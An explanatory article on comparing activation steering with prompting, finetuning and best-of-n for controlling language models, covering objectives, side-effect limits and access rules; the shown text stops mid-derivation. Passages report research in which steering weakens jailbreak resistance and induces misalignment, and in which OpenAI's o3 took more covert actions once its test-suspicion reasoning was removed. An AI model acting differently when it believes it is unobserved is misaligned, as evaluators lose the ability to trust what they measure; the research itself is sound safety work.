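# White-box and black-box methods for controlling language models: how to compare them fairly, and what the comparisons show

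## Two ways to change what a language model does

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Chat assistants run on such models. After the main training has ended, developers and researchers often want to change how a model behaves, for example to make it more truthful or stricter about a format. Black-box methods do this from outside the model, by rewriting the instructions, training the model further or picking the best of several answers. White-box methods alter the numbers that the model computes while producing an answer. Understanding which works better in practice requires a rough picture of what happens inside the model.

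### From text to next-token probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists then go through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new list for every token from the previous layer's lists (*ReFT*, 2024). The lists that the layers compute are the model's activations. The model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 lists, or about 13 million numbers.

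Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms each token's activation separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the new activation as the sum of the old activation and the two parts' contributions, so neither part replaces the old activation. Anything else that someone adds to an activation also carries forward, and all later layers compute from the altered version.

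After the last layer, the model turns the last token's activation into one score for each token in its vocabulary. It uses the last token because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last has access to the whole text. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Suppose a user has written that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and only three tokens could open the reply: "Yes" with a score of 2, "Actually" with 1 and "Well" with 0. Their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The model draws a token at random according to these probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

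### Where each method acts

Suppose the assistant in that invented example tends to endorse users' false statements, and its developer wants to stop this. The developer could try intervening in four places.

Prompting changes the model's input. The developer puts an instruction such as "correct the user's factual mistakes" before the conversation, perhaps with a few sample exchanges. These tokens pass through the same layers as the rest of the input, and attention carries information from them to later tokens.

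Finetuning changes the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what each layer does to its input. The developer collects conversations in which an assistant corrects false statements, and a training procedure adjusts the weights to make such replies more probable. Training can also use rewards instead of example replies, as when human raters compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Full finetuning adjusts every weight, while LoRA, a popular method that needs fewer computing resources, keeps the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on.

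Best-of-n selects among the model's outputs without changing the input or the weights. Because the model draws tokens at random, the same prompt gives different answers, and in the invented case roughly one reply in four would open with "Actually". The developer samples n answers, and a selector, which may be another model or a simple rule, scores them and keeps the best. This takes n answers' worth of computing for each one the user sees.

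Steering changes the activations while the model is running. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) describes the most common version and its alternatives. In the most common version, the developer starts with pairs of examples that contain the same false statement, followed in one by a reply that corrects it and in the other by a reply that goes along with it. The developer records the activations at one layer for both examples and averages the differences across pairs. This average is the steering vector, a fixed direction that the developer multiplies by a number, the steering strength, and adds to the activations as the model writes. If "Yes" scored 2 points higher than "Actually", and steering lowers the score of "Yes" by 1 and raises that of "Actually" by 1, the two words swap probabilities. Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE),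 a small network that rewrites activations as a few active "features" out of many thousands. Researchers train it without labels, then look for a feature that matches the behaviour they want to control.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's computation as a path through a landscape. Finetuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path. Best-of-n, the fourth method, runs the computation several times. Prompting and finetuning also work through the activations, so white-box methods differ only in setting them directly.

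### Why the inside might help

Much of the optimism about steering rests on the idea that models represent concepts as directions among their activations. If there is a direction for "this statement is false", a handful of examples might be enough to find it, and pushing the activations along it might change behaviour in situations very unlike the examples. Finetuning on the same examples could easily teach the model something specific to those conversations instead. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which Dunefsky and Cohan learned steering vectors from a single example.

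Steering might also work where instructions fail. A prompt works only if the model acts on it, and small changes in the wording or the order of examples can alter the result. Steering edits the model's activations, so it doesn't depend on the model's compliance in the same way. One can also switch steering off at once or increase it gradually, whereas finetuning is hard to undo and may damage unrelated abilities. Ostermann and colleagues rate steering well on precision and reversibility for similar reasons, though they base the ratings on a qualitative reading of published results and call them indicative. They also warn that a model may represent several concepts in overlapping directions, so steering one concept can change others.

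*Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), from the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, estimates that 30 to 60 full-time researchers are applying lightweight tools such as steering vectors to concrete safety problems, without first trying to reverse-engineer the whole network.

### Why it might not

Sceptics of steering can point out that developers train assistants extensively to follow instructions, so a prompt uses an ability the model was trained to have. A steering vector may put the model into an internal state that rarely or never occurred in training, and the later layers may not process that state well.

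The other sceptical argument is that ordinary training can already change the same internals. Wang and colleagues have some of the most direct evidence. They finetuned Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, on narrow tasks that had shown surprisingly broad effects in earlier work. In one, the model is trained to choose the risky option in made-up scenarios and afterwards describes itself as risk-seeking. They trained a LoRA add-on at a single layer and measured what it added to the activations on 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The 40 additions nearly all lay along a single line, so the add-on was in effect a steering vector, even though the training procedure was not designed to produce one.

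Wang and colleagues also trained steering vectors from scratch on the same tasks. These did as well as LoRA or better, except on a task with a hidden trigger, where both methods failed the test of broader generalisation. The result gives each side some support. Finetuning found the useful direction without anyone examining the model's internals, as the sceptics argue, but a single vector was enough to replace a much larger add-on. The tasks were also few and simple, so they give little reason to assume that finetuning a model for, say, legal drafting amounts to adding one direction.

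*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the same overlap mathematically. Suppose a weight matrix W multiplies an activation h. Finetuning changes W by a small amount ΔW, which shifts the output by ΔW·h, while steering changes h by a small amount Δh, which shifts the output by W·Δh. The paper works out when these shifts match for the kind of feed-forward block that most current models use. An activation edit before the block misses the part of finetuning's effect that comes from changing the block's last weight matrix, but an edit after the block can supply it. Edits trained on the complete output of each layer came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full finetuning's accuracy on average, with 0.04% as many trained parameters.

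This equivalence is limited, so combining the two methods can help. A layer's output is roughly its input plus what the feed-forward part computes from it. Finetuning the feed-forward part can change only the computed term, while an edit after the layer acts on the sum and has trouble changing the two terms differently. Training with both methods together can adjust each term separately. When Adila and colleagues did this without a constraint, the combination barely beat either method alone, because both learned much the same correction. With a constraint that kept the corrections different, the combination improved on the better single method by up to 3.8%.

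These edits were trained functions that respond to the activation they receive. A plain steering vector is much less flexible because it adds the same thing whatever the input, so the near-tie with full finetuning is little evidence of how well steering vectors work. Still, if both routes can often produce similar internal changes, the case for white-box methods has to rest on more than the changes they can make. Experiments would have to show that they find the right change from less data, with less damage, or where the usual methods get stuck.

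### The 2025 funding call

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, asked for those experiments in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025). It offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas, with applications due by 15 April 2025. The funder marked "Applications of white-box techniques" as one of its favourite areas. It said that interpretability, the study of what models compute internally, had so far found few real-world uses, and that there were few known cases of its methods outperforming black-box ones.

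Open Philanthropy's detailed guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), sets out how a test should work. Researchers specify an objective and a set of "affordances", which are the data and model access they may use. They then investigate whether any white-box technique, alone or combined with black-box ones, outperforms the best black-box technique. The guide makes comparison with the strongest available baselines a condition of eligibility, so beating a hastily written prompt would not count. Testing combinations matters because a white-box method that loses on its own may still improve a good prompt.

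Open Philanthropy also wanted two of the optimists' claims tested. The first, which the guide attributes to "some", was that white-box steering generalises better from a limited set of examples. The second was that steering might succeed in specific situations where prompting and finetuning fail. As examples, Open Philanthropy suggested models that keep concealing information under direct questioning and tasks that need long, detailed prompts.

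Such comparisons were still rare a year later. Ostermann and colleagues observed in April 2026 that researchers mostly compare steering methods with one another or with prompts, and seldom with finetuning.

### Where the line falls

Finetuning is hard to classify because it changes the inside of the model, yet Open Philanthropy lists it among the baselines that white-box methods have to beat. The reason is that finetuning requires no knowledge of what any weight or activation means. The developer supplies examples or rewards, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights. Many developers finetune through a company's online service and never see a weight. On this view finetuning is a black-box method, and it counts as one in the comparisons that adopt the framing of Open Philanthropy's call.

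Papers on AI auditing use "white-box" differently. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, count the ability to finetune as white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class finetuning on one's own data as "grey-box" and finetuning with one's own loss function, the formula that training minimises, as white-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists custom finetuning under "outside-the-box" access, along with training data and documentation. These usages don't really conflict with Open Philanthropy's, because the auditing papers classify what an outside auditor may be allowed to do, whereas Open Philanthropy classified techniques by whether they exploit the model's internals. But "white-box access helped" can mean quite different things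 in the two literatures.

Representation finetuning is harder to classify because it edits activations, as steering does, but uses the same training examples and training goal as ordinary finetuning. Its best-known form, LoReFT, freezes all the weights and trains a small function that rewrites the activations at chosen layers and token positions. *ReFT*, the paper that introduced the method, presents it as a drop-in replacement for LoRA. Ostermann and colleagues classify it as steering. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests how well methods can make a model bring up a given concept, groups it with LoRA and full finetuning as "non-steering baselines", but counts its close relative ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction, as steering.

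Whether LoReFT counts as a finetuning method or a white-box method changes which group scores higher. On AxBench's scale from 0 to 2, LoReFT averaged 0.741, LoRA 0.615 and ReFT-r1 0.543. Finetuning therefore beats the best white-box method if it includes LoReFT, but loses if LoReFT is counted as white-box. (Full finetuning, which Wu and colleagues ran only on the smaller of their two models, also scored below LoReFT there.) Prompting averaged 0.894, so it leads under either grouping. Classification also affects how to read the results of Adila and colleagues, who call their trained edits steering and report that these outperform LoRA. Under AxBench's grouping, both methods would count as finetuning.

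LoReFT is white-box under the plain definition because it edits activations. If it outperforms black-box methods, that gives a developer good reason to think access to activations is worth having. It is much weaker evidence that understanding a model's internals helps, because training finds the edit without anyone having to interpret the model.

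## Stating the objective and the limits on damage

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with prompting on several kinds of behaviour. For personality traits and misaligned behaviour, steering brought out the trait at least as strongly as prompting did. But across all the trials, steered answers averaged 49.3 for coherence, while prompted ones averaged about 88. Steered answers also averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompting baselines. Steering could be considered the better method if only the trait matters, but it is clearly worse if the answers also have to be usable. To get a definite result, researchers have to decide before the experiment what they want to change and how much damage they will accept.

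### The parts of an objective

Suppose the invented assistant from the previous section has 8 billion parameters, or weights. Its developer writes 400 test questions, each containing a false statement by the user, and the assistant endorses the statement in 160 of them (40%). The target behaviour is endorsing false statements, and the developer wants to reduce it.

A model can meet the objective of suppressing a behaviour simply because it is broken and does very little. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports an example from a test of how strongly to steer Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, towards misaligned behaviour. At a steering strength of 1, all 313 answers were coherent and only one counted as misaligned. At strength 5, measured misalignment was also low, but only four of the 313 answers were still coherent. A broken model can also meet the objective of producing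 a behaviour. For example, a model that endlessly repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" meets the objective of mentioning the bridge.

The hypothetical developer therefore sets two limits on side effects. Agreement with users' true statements may fall by at most 2 percentage points, because otherwise the assistant could avoid endorsing falsehoods by contradicting everybody. Judged quality must stay at 95% or more of its original level, so a score of 8 out of 10 could fall no lower than 7.6. This limit rules out gibberish and milder problems such as rambling.

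Some of the 400 test questions should cover topics that are missing from the training examples, and the developer should report results for familiar and unfamiliar topics separately. If all the training examples concern geography, a method may learn to correct only mistakes about geography. Without questions on unfamiliar topics, the experiment couldn't test the claim that steering generalises better from a few examples, which was one of Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding this work.

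Finally, the developer needs a rule for picking the winner. In the invented example, the developer tests one version of each method, with all its settings fixed. The winner is the method with the lowest endorsement rate on the 400 questions among those that stay within both limits. If a method breaks either limit, the developer scores it at the original 40%, because leaving the assistant unchanged would be better. Small gaps can arise by chance, so the rule also needs a statistical test.

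Fixing the settings matters because otherwise a developer could report a method's gain at a strong setting and its damage at a weak one. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for steering methods, tests control, preserved abilities and robustness under stress at a single fixed setting. The rule also needs to be fixed in advance, because a developer who relaxed the 2-point limit to 5 points after seeing the results could change which method wins.

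### Replacing the best black-box method or adding to it

An experiment could support two claims about a white-box method. One is that it can replace the best black-box method, meaning that it does better on its own. The other is that it adds something to that black-box method, meaning that the two together do better than the black-box method alone.

Whether a white-box method beats a prompt is a separate question from whether adding it to the prompt helps. As Open Philanthropy pointed out, a method that loses to the prompt on its own can still help in combination, for instance by correcting errors that a good prompt misses. A steering vector could also beat the prompt on its own but do worse in combination, if the two together push the assistant into contradicting true statements.

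For most developers the second claim probably matters more, because they already have a prompt and keeping it is little trouble. Replacing it becomes worth considering when the prompt itself is the problem, for instance because it is very long. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) also mentions prompt injection, where someone else's text overrides the developer's instructions. But if injection is the reason for preferring steering, the test inputs should include injection attempts, because otherwise the experiment doesn't measure that advantage.

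The second claim is also easier to support with an unfair comparison. A combined method gets a second component and a second round of tuning, and almost any reasonable addition might help a little. To show that the gain comes from the white-box part, researchers should give the black-box side a second component too, for example by finetuning the model and then prompting it.

### Weighing gain against damage

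Nearly every method involves some trade-off between the intended change and the quality of the answers. Researchers have dealt with this by combining the two into one score, comparing gains at the same level of coherence, or plotting the whole trade-off.

AxBench, the concept-mention benchmark by Wu and colleagues, uses a combined score. An LLM judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's outputs, gives each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2. They cover how well the answer incorporates the concept, how well it relates to the instruction, and how fluent it is. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings a, b and c:

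score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

The harmonic mean of ratings of 2, 2 and 1 is 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5, and for ratings of 2, 1 and 1 it is 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method has to do at least passably on all three. An ordinary average would give 1.33 for ratings of 2, 2 and 0, which would let a method score quite well by inserting the concept into irrelevant text.

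The drawback is that very different failures get the same score. A fluent, helpful answer that leaves out the concept gets 0, and so does a string of gibberish about the concept. A developer could accept the first but not the second. Averages are also hard to interpret. An average of 0.6 could mean that half the answers scored 1.2 and the rest 0, or that 30% were perfect and the rest scored 0.

The order of the arithmetic also matters. Suppose two answers have ratings of 2, 2, 0 and 0, 2, 2. The harmonic mean of each answer's ratings is 0, so the average score is 0. But if one first averages each rating across the two answers, the results are 1, 2 and 1, and their harmonic mean is 1.2. Anyone comparing scores between papers needs to know which order each paper used.

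The second approach compares methods at the same level of coherence. Suppose steering gives a trait score of 40 with coherence of 90 at strength 2, and a trait score of 60 with coherence of 80 at strength 3. A prompt gives a trait score of 55 with coherence of 85. Linear interpolation between the two steering results gives a trait score of about 50 at coherence 85, so the prompt is better at that level, although steering reached the highest trait score. Heyman and Vandeputte controlled for coherence when they tested steering methods that imitate a prompt's effect on the activations. Their methods' lead over earlier steering methods was clearest among highly coherent answers, which comparing trait scores alone could have hidden.

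The main weakness of matching is that the winner may depend on the level of coherence chosen. Matching also takes some care with prompts, because they have no strength setting. The simplest solution is to adjust the steering strength until the steered outputs are as coherent as the prompted ones.

A looser version sets a minimum instead of an exact level. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tuned steering vectors by looking for the strongest trait expression with average coherence of at least 75. The search began with whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, then continued in steps of 0.1 around the best one. Each combination in the first search was tested on only five questions, so a setting could easily pass or fail the minimum by chance. Differences above the minimum also don't count, so a coherence of 76 is treated the same as 95. The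 invented developer's limits work like this too, which is reasonable if the developer doesn't mind a quality loss of up to 5%. A developer who does mind should set a stricter limit.

The third approach is to plot gain against damage at every strength. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) did this for seven "question modes", measuring how well the output matched the intended mode. In five of them, the match improved at first while the score for fluency and format stayed high, but at large strengths that score fell. One plot joins the points with a line only while this score is above 4.0, so readers can see where the gains stop being usable.

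Wu and colleagues plotted such curves in addition to their combined score. Stronger steering always made answers less relevant to the instruction. At the earlier layers, the concept rating rose and then fell as steering got stronger. Among the steering methods, ReFT-r1 had the highest concept rating at every level of relevance, so the choice of level did not change which method was best. When two curves cross, the better method depends on whether the acceptable damage is above or below the crossing point.

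Curves are the most informative of these options, but they take many more runs and don't always produce a winner. The best compromise is probably to pick the winner using limits fixed in advance and publish the curves as well. Readers who would accept more or less damage than the invented developer can then work out which method would have won under their own limits.

### Damage to other behaviours

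Coherence and relevance only describe the answers to the test questions, so a change can leave both intact and still alter how the model behaves elsewhere. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured such effects across 18 datasets in *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark first released in 2025 as SteeringControl. They applied five steering methods to three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each time, they steered one behaviour, by suppressing refusals, reducing made-up claims or reducing social bias, and then tested the model on everything else in the benchmark, from science questions to flattery and political opinions.

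They used two measures, effectiveness and entanglement. Effectiveness is the gain on the target divided by the room for improvement, so going from 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale that ends at 1 counts as 0.5. Entanglement summarises the changes in all the other behaviours as the square root of the average squared change, which gives large changes extra weight. If two behaviours stay the same and a third moves by 0.3, entanglement is about 0.17, whereas the plain average would be 0.1. Squaring also removes the sign, so improvements raise entanglement as much as damage does, and telling them apart requires the results for individual behaviours.

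Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement below 2% in every case. Social behaviours, such as flattery and trying to prolong the conversation, and moral and political judgement changed much more, with entanglement above 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% on the other two models. The extremes were far larger, with some social behaviours getting worse by up to 76% and suppressing refusals lowering scores on commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against made-up claims shifted political views by as much as 25% to the right on one model and 28% to the left on another.

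A developer who checked only a reasoning benchmark would have missed nearly all of this. When Siu and colleagues suppressed refusals, one of the behaviours that got worse was sycophancy, or uncritical agreement with users. Making an assistant less prone to refuse could therefore create the problem that the developer in the example is trying to reduce.

Siu and colleagues also divide effectiveness by entanglement, but this ratio has the same problem as other combined scores, because a tiny change with almost no side effects can get an excellent ratio and be of little use. On Qwen-2.5-7B, one method for reducing bias had a ratio of 8.37, and one for suppressing refusals had 4.62. Yet bias steering always closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, while the refusal method closed more than half.

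Some of the damage seems to come from careless tuning. By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that shifted the model's next-token probabilities too far on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, steering was more effective against refusals and made-up claims, but entanglement often more than doubled. For refusals, conditional steering, which applies the vector only when a prompt's activations resemble those of the target inputs, was as effective as unfiltered steering and kept entanglement close to the filtered level. It worked poorly for bias because the bias questions were too similar to ordinary instructions, so the method applied the vector when it shouldn't have.

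The benchmark didn't test any black-box methods, so these results provide little evidence about whether steering does more damage than they do. Siu and colleagues cite earlier work in which finetuning weakened safety and training on human feedback increased sycophancy. A comparison should therefore apply the same limits and side-effect tests to every method.

### Damage under changed conditions

Even thorough side-effect tests may miss damage that appears only when the inputs change. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three things that steering should preserve. The first is general ability, such as fluency and mathematics. The second is behaviour closely related to the target. For example, a model steered to stop refusing harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones. The third is the same related behaviour under changed conditions, such as when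 someone tries to trick the model. Of the 12 earlier methods and benchmarks they reviewed, eight had checked general ability, two had at least partly checked related behaviour, and none had checked it under changed conditions.

Their main experiment used five steering methods to reduce unnecessary refusals in four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They learned the vectors from 256 training examples, then used a separate 100 to choose the steering strength that gave the biggest gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. The training data also included refusals of harmful requests, to make the vectors less likely to weaken those refusals. To test changed conditions, they added each of 25 jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's safeguards, to the start of 100 harmful requests.

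On Llama-3.1-8B, compliance with harmless requests from the familiar dataset rose from 84% to between 88% and 94%, depending on the method. Safety on ordinary harmful requests, scored by a separate harm classifier, went from 0.97 to between 0.87 and 0.98. On these results alone, four of the five methods would have seemed to do almost no damage. With jailbreaks, the unsteered model scored 0.55 for safety, and steering lowered this to between 0.25 and 0.36. Jailbreak safety also fell on the other three models, by 5 to 18 points.

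Goyal and Daumé looked for the cause in the model's activations and found that a jailbreak, which disguises a harmful request, produces activations close to those of harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore also makes it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones. Adding ordinary harmful requests to the training data doesn't fix this, because their activations lie in a different region.

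The same thing happened in a second experiment, unrelated to attacks, which aimed to make models rely on a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. With no text, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy changed by at most 6 points. But the steered models had become too ready to use whatever text they were given. When the text was on a related topic but didn't answer the question, such as a passage about the 1996 basketball championship for a question about 1994, accuracy fell from 46% to between 21% and 25%.

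This is strong evidence that ordinary tests can make steering look more precise than it is, at least for small models. But Goyal and Daumé compared the steered models only with unsteered ones, so we can't tell from their results whether prompting or finetuning would have done better. A prompt telling a model to refuse less might also make it more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

For the invented developer, the related behaviour is agreeing with true statements, which users may phrase differently from the training examples. If those examples contain only confident users, a method might teach the assistant to contradict anyone who sounds unsure, including people who are right. The test should therefore include some true statements that begin with "I might be wrong, but", and the 2-point limit should apply to those separately.

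## Fixing what each side may use

The invented developer now has an objective, two limits on damage and a rule for picking the winner, but the outcome can still depend on what each method may use. This includes the data and model access that Open Philanthropy mentioned, as well as computing power, tuning and help from other models. If one side gets more of any of these, it may win for reasons unrelated to where it acts on the model.

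### Access to the model

Each kind of access adds some methods to those available with the kinds above it:

| Access | Methods it adds | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text in and out | Prompting; best-of-n with a selector that reads finished answers | Everyone who uses the model |
| Next-token probabilities | Selectors that use the model's own probabilities | Developers, users of open weights, some customers and outside evaluators |
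| A finetuning service | Finetuning on one's own examples, with the settings the company offers | Developers, some customers and outside evaluators |
| Weights and gradients | Full finetuning, LoRA, training on custom rewards, automatic prompt search | Developers and users of open weights |
| Activations | Steering, SAEs, LoReFT | Developers and users of open weights; outside evaluators only rarely |

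Next-token probabilities also let a developer tune a method with fewer sampled replies. In the Great Wall example, a developer who has them can see that the assistant opens with "Actually" 24% of the time, while one who sees only text would have to sample many replies to estimate this. Companies have a reason to withhold the probabilities, because outsiders can use them to work out details such as a model's size, as Charnock and colleagues note.

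Gradients show how a small change in each weight would affect the output, and ordinary training depends on them. A company's finetuning service computes them for the customer, but this kind of access is shrinking. In May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve finetuning to organisations that had never used it. In July it extended this to organisations that hadn't run a finetuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers. Existing finetuned models will run until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. A comparison without finetuning would be realistic for customers who have lost the service, but those customers can't steer the model either.

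Outside evaluators' access to models changed during 2026. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* described this access as often limited to text and left to the developer's discretion, though government institutes and a few non-profits had deeper access. Charnock and colleagues wrote, also in January, that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access to a closed model. By September, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the heads of frontier companies had committed to hosting evaluators with employee-like access. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to monitor and debug training.

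### Data, computing and help

The other permissions depend more on budget than on role.

Every method can use labelled data, which here means conversations marked to show which replies are right. Finetuning trains on it, and steering averages activations over it. A prompt writer can look for patterns in it or copy some of it into the prompt, and best-of-n can use it to train or check a selector.

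A tuning trial sets up one version of a method and scores it on practice questions. For prompting, a version is one wording. For steering, it is one combination of layer and strength, and for finetuning, one combination of settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Trials usually need calls to an LLM judge, so a limit on judge calls also limits tuning. Outside evaluators may get few trials. *Frontier AI Auditing* complains that their rate limits are often very low and that a model update halfway through can invalidate earlier results.

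Training uses compute once, while answering uses it on every request. Long prompts and best-of-n increase the compute needed for each answer, while a steering vector adds almost none. A developer with heavy traffic might therefore accept a large amount of training compute to keep the compute per answer low.

Finally, a stronger model can write the prompt or the training examples, or act as the selector. Anyone who can pay for such a model can get this help if the provider's terms allow it, but papers can easily omit it when describing a method.

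### The equal-permissions rule

In a comparison, every method should be allowed to use whatever any other method may use. Anyone who can edit a model's activations can usually also finetune it, so a white-box method has to beat finetuning as well as prompting, unless the researchers give a good reason for excluding finetuning.

The reason is mostly practical. Adding a vector at a middle layer requires running the model with custom code, which for open models means having the weights. Two classifications of access by auditing researchers also imply that anyone with enough access to steer a model has enough to finetune it. Casper and colleagues list finetuning, interpretability and attacks on activations as possible at the same levels of access, including one where auditors can run any process on the model but can't copy its weights. Charnock and colleagues require a higher level of access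 for editing activations than for finetuning on one's own data. Open Philanthropy's guide names training on human feedback and adversarial training as further baselines, where appropriate.

There could be exceptions, such as an evaluator who can steer a model but not finetune it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes how Anthropic tested its models Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview while suppressing internal representations linked to the suspicion of being in a test. Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, wants companies that do this to offer outside evaluators an equivalent "steerable endpoint". Leaving finetuning out would be fair for an evaluator who had only this endpoint. But Apollo Research also includes finetuning in the minimum access that it thinks evaluators need.

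Methods with equal permissions don't have to use everything they are allowed. If steering needs only 20 of the labelled conversations to match what finetuning achieves with 200, that is an important advantage. Showing it requires running both methods at several data sizes, because a comparison that gives steering 20 conversations and finetuning none doesn't measure how much data each method needs.

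### Reasons for leaving finetuning out

One possible reason is that there is no time to train. For small models and small datasets this is rarely convincing. Suppose the invented developer finetunes the 8-billion-parameter assistant on 200 conversations of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times, for a total of 300,000 tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

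6 × 8 billion × 300,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations

A modern GPU that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about 72 seconds, plus a few minutes to load the model and save the result. Collecting the conversations would take much longer, but steering needs them too. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had only about a week, which would still have been enough time for a job of this size. The reason is stronger for very large models, or when a problem must be fixed within seconds, but prompting is still available in those cases and is faster to set up than steering.

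Another reason is that the developer has to switch the control on for some requests and off for others. A single fully finetuned copy of the model can't do this, but LoRA can. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used program for running language models, describes a set-up that swaps LoRA add-ons for each request, so that five customers who each need 10% of a GPU can share one. According to the *LoRA Adapters* page of vLLM's documentation, the overhead is minimal, though requests for many different add-ons may slow each other down. This reason is stronger if the control has to change within a single answer, for example if the assistant should become more sceptical only after it reaches a doubtful claim. Standard tools switch add-ons only between requests, so switching them partway through an answer would take custom engineering.

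The third reason, that the model must stay unaltered, is ambiguous. If only the original weights must be preserved, LoRA is acceptable because the developer can detach the add-on. If the model's computation must stay the same, neither LoRA nor steering is acceptable.

This reason is strongest in safety evaluations, where evaluators want to know how the existing model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Finetuning the model on examples of that behaviour could teach it what they are trying to measure. Anthropic avoided this problem by using steering, and found some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour.

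But even here, there is an alternative to steering that doesn't change the weights. When Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model to remove passages in which it suspected a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. Ordinary customers often can't edit text that a model has already written, but anyone with enough access to steer the model normally can. A steering method for the same purpose should therefore have to outperform this kind of editing.

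### Small differences that decide the result

The most obvious way to break the rule is to give only one side the data. Suppose the developer builds a steering vector from the labelled conversations, while a colleague who has never seen them writes the prompt. The conversations might show that the assistant mostly gives in when users claim to be experts. If the colleague knew this, the prompt could warn the assistant about it. Because the colleague doesn't, part of steering's lead would come from the data, and the developer might wrongly credit that part to having access to activations.

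Unequal tuning is easier to miss. Suppose steering truly lowers the endorsement rate from 40% to 30% at each of 20 strengths, and a single prompt does the same. The developer scores every version on 50 practice questions. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The lowest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations below the mean, so the best strength will seem to lower the rate to about 18%, while the prompt will show about 30%.

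Testing the chosen strength on fresh questions removes this illusion, but more trials also give a real advantage. If the true rates at the 20 strengths vary around 30% with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best one will be near 21%. Twenty prompts with the same spread would include one just as good, but a developer who writes only one prompt is unlikely to write that one. AxBench had this imbalance. It used one prompt per concept but tuned the strength for each concept, and prompting still came first.

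Help from a stronger model can distort the result in either direction. The assistant may endorse some of the 160 false statements because it doesn't know they are false. If a stronger model writes the corrections used for finetuning, the assistant may learn some of the missing facts from them. A steering vector is the same for every input, so it can hardly convey those facts even if the same stronger model writes its example pairs. Finetuning might then win because of what the stronger model knows. If only the steering side gets well-written examples, the comparison favors steering instead. Giving both sides the same examples makes the comparison fair, but the developer should still report where the examples came from, because the result might change without the stronger model's help.

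### States that no prompt can reach

Giving both sides the same permissions doesn't make the methods equally powerful. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that, under certain assumptions, almost surely no prompt can produce the same activations as steering. "Non-surjective" here means that the function from prompts to activations doesn't reach every point in the activation space.

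The intuition is that prompts could in principle all be listed, because they are strings of tokens from a finite vocabulary. Each prompt produces a single activation at a given layer and token position, so the activations that prompts can produce are separate points in a continuous space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. If one starts at such a point and moves a random distance in a random direction, the probability of landing exactly on another is zero.

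Real steering vectors aren't random, because developers compute them from the model's own activations. To cover this case, Mishra and colleagues take any two prompts s and s′ and define

g(Θ) = ‖a(s′) − (b(s) + v)‖²

Here Θ is the model's weights, a(s′) is the activation that s′ produces without steering, and b(s) is the activation that s produces just before the steering vector v is added. The function g is zero only if steering on s gives exactly the same activation as s′ produces without steering.

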